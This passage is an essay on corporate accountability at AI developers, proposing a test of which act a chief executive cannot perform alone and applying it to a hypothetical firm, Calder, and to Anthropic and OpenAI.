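Anyone judging a company can ask it to name one act that the chief executive cannot do alone, and then ask who would refuse, what record would survive and which outsider would learn of it. Each answer should be specific. "Our safety team" is a weak answer to who would refuse, because the chief executive may be able to reorganise the team.

Calder's chief executive cannot add a line to the live prompt alone. If she tried, the release program would assign an approver, who might be Osei. He could refuse safely only if she needed the board committee's consent to dismiss him, so Calder should give its approvers the same protection as its reporting officer. Her rejected proposal would stay in the tamper-evident log, where the auditor would read it. Calder can rehearse this once a year by having the chief executive submit a harmful change and checking whether anyone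 rejects it, with a safeguard that blocks its release either way.

If the chief executive also owned most of the company, she could replace the board committee and then dismiss Osei. Calder would need an outsider with power of its own. For example, a hospital's contract could require 90 days' notice before the committee or the approval rules change, and let the hospital leave without penalty if either changes.

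Anthropic does well on the test if the act is amending its safety policy. The board could refuse, and the change log and archived versions would show the public what had changed. Anthropic does less well if the act is secretly changing a model's weights. A second employee has to approve access, but that employee works for the same chief executive, and Anthropic does not claim that its security would withstand sophisticated insiders. METR's team might find out if someone told it or the logs were intact.

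At OpenAI, the act could be releasing a model that the Safety and Security Committee has halted. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would be the person to refuse, and its minutes might be the surviving record. The outsider is harder to name, because the embedded assessors see only the models, data and employees that OpenAI has agreed to show them.
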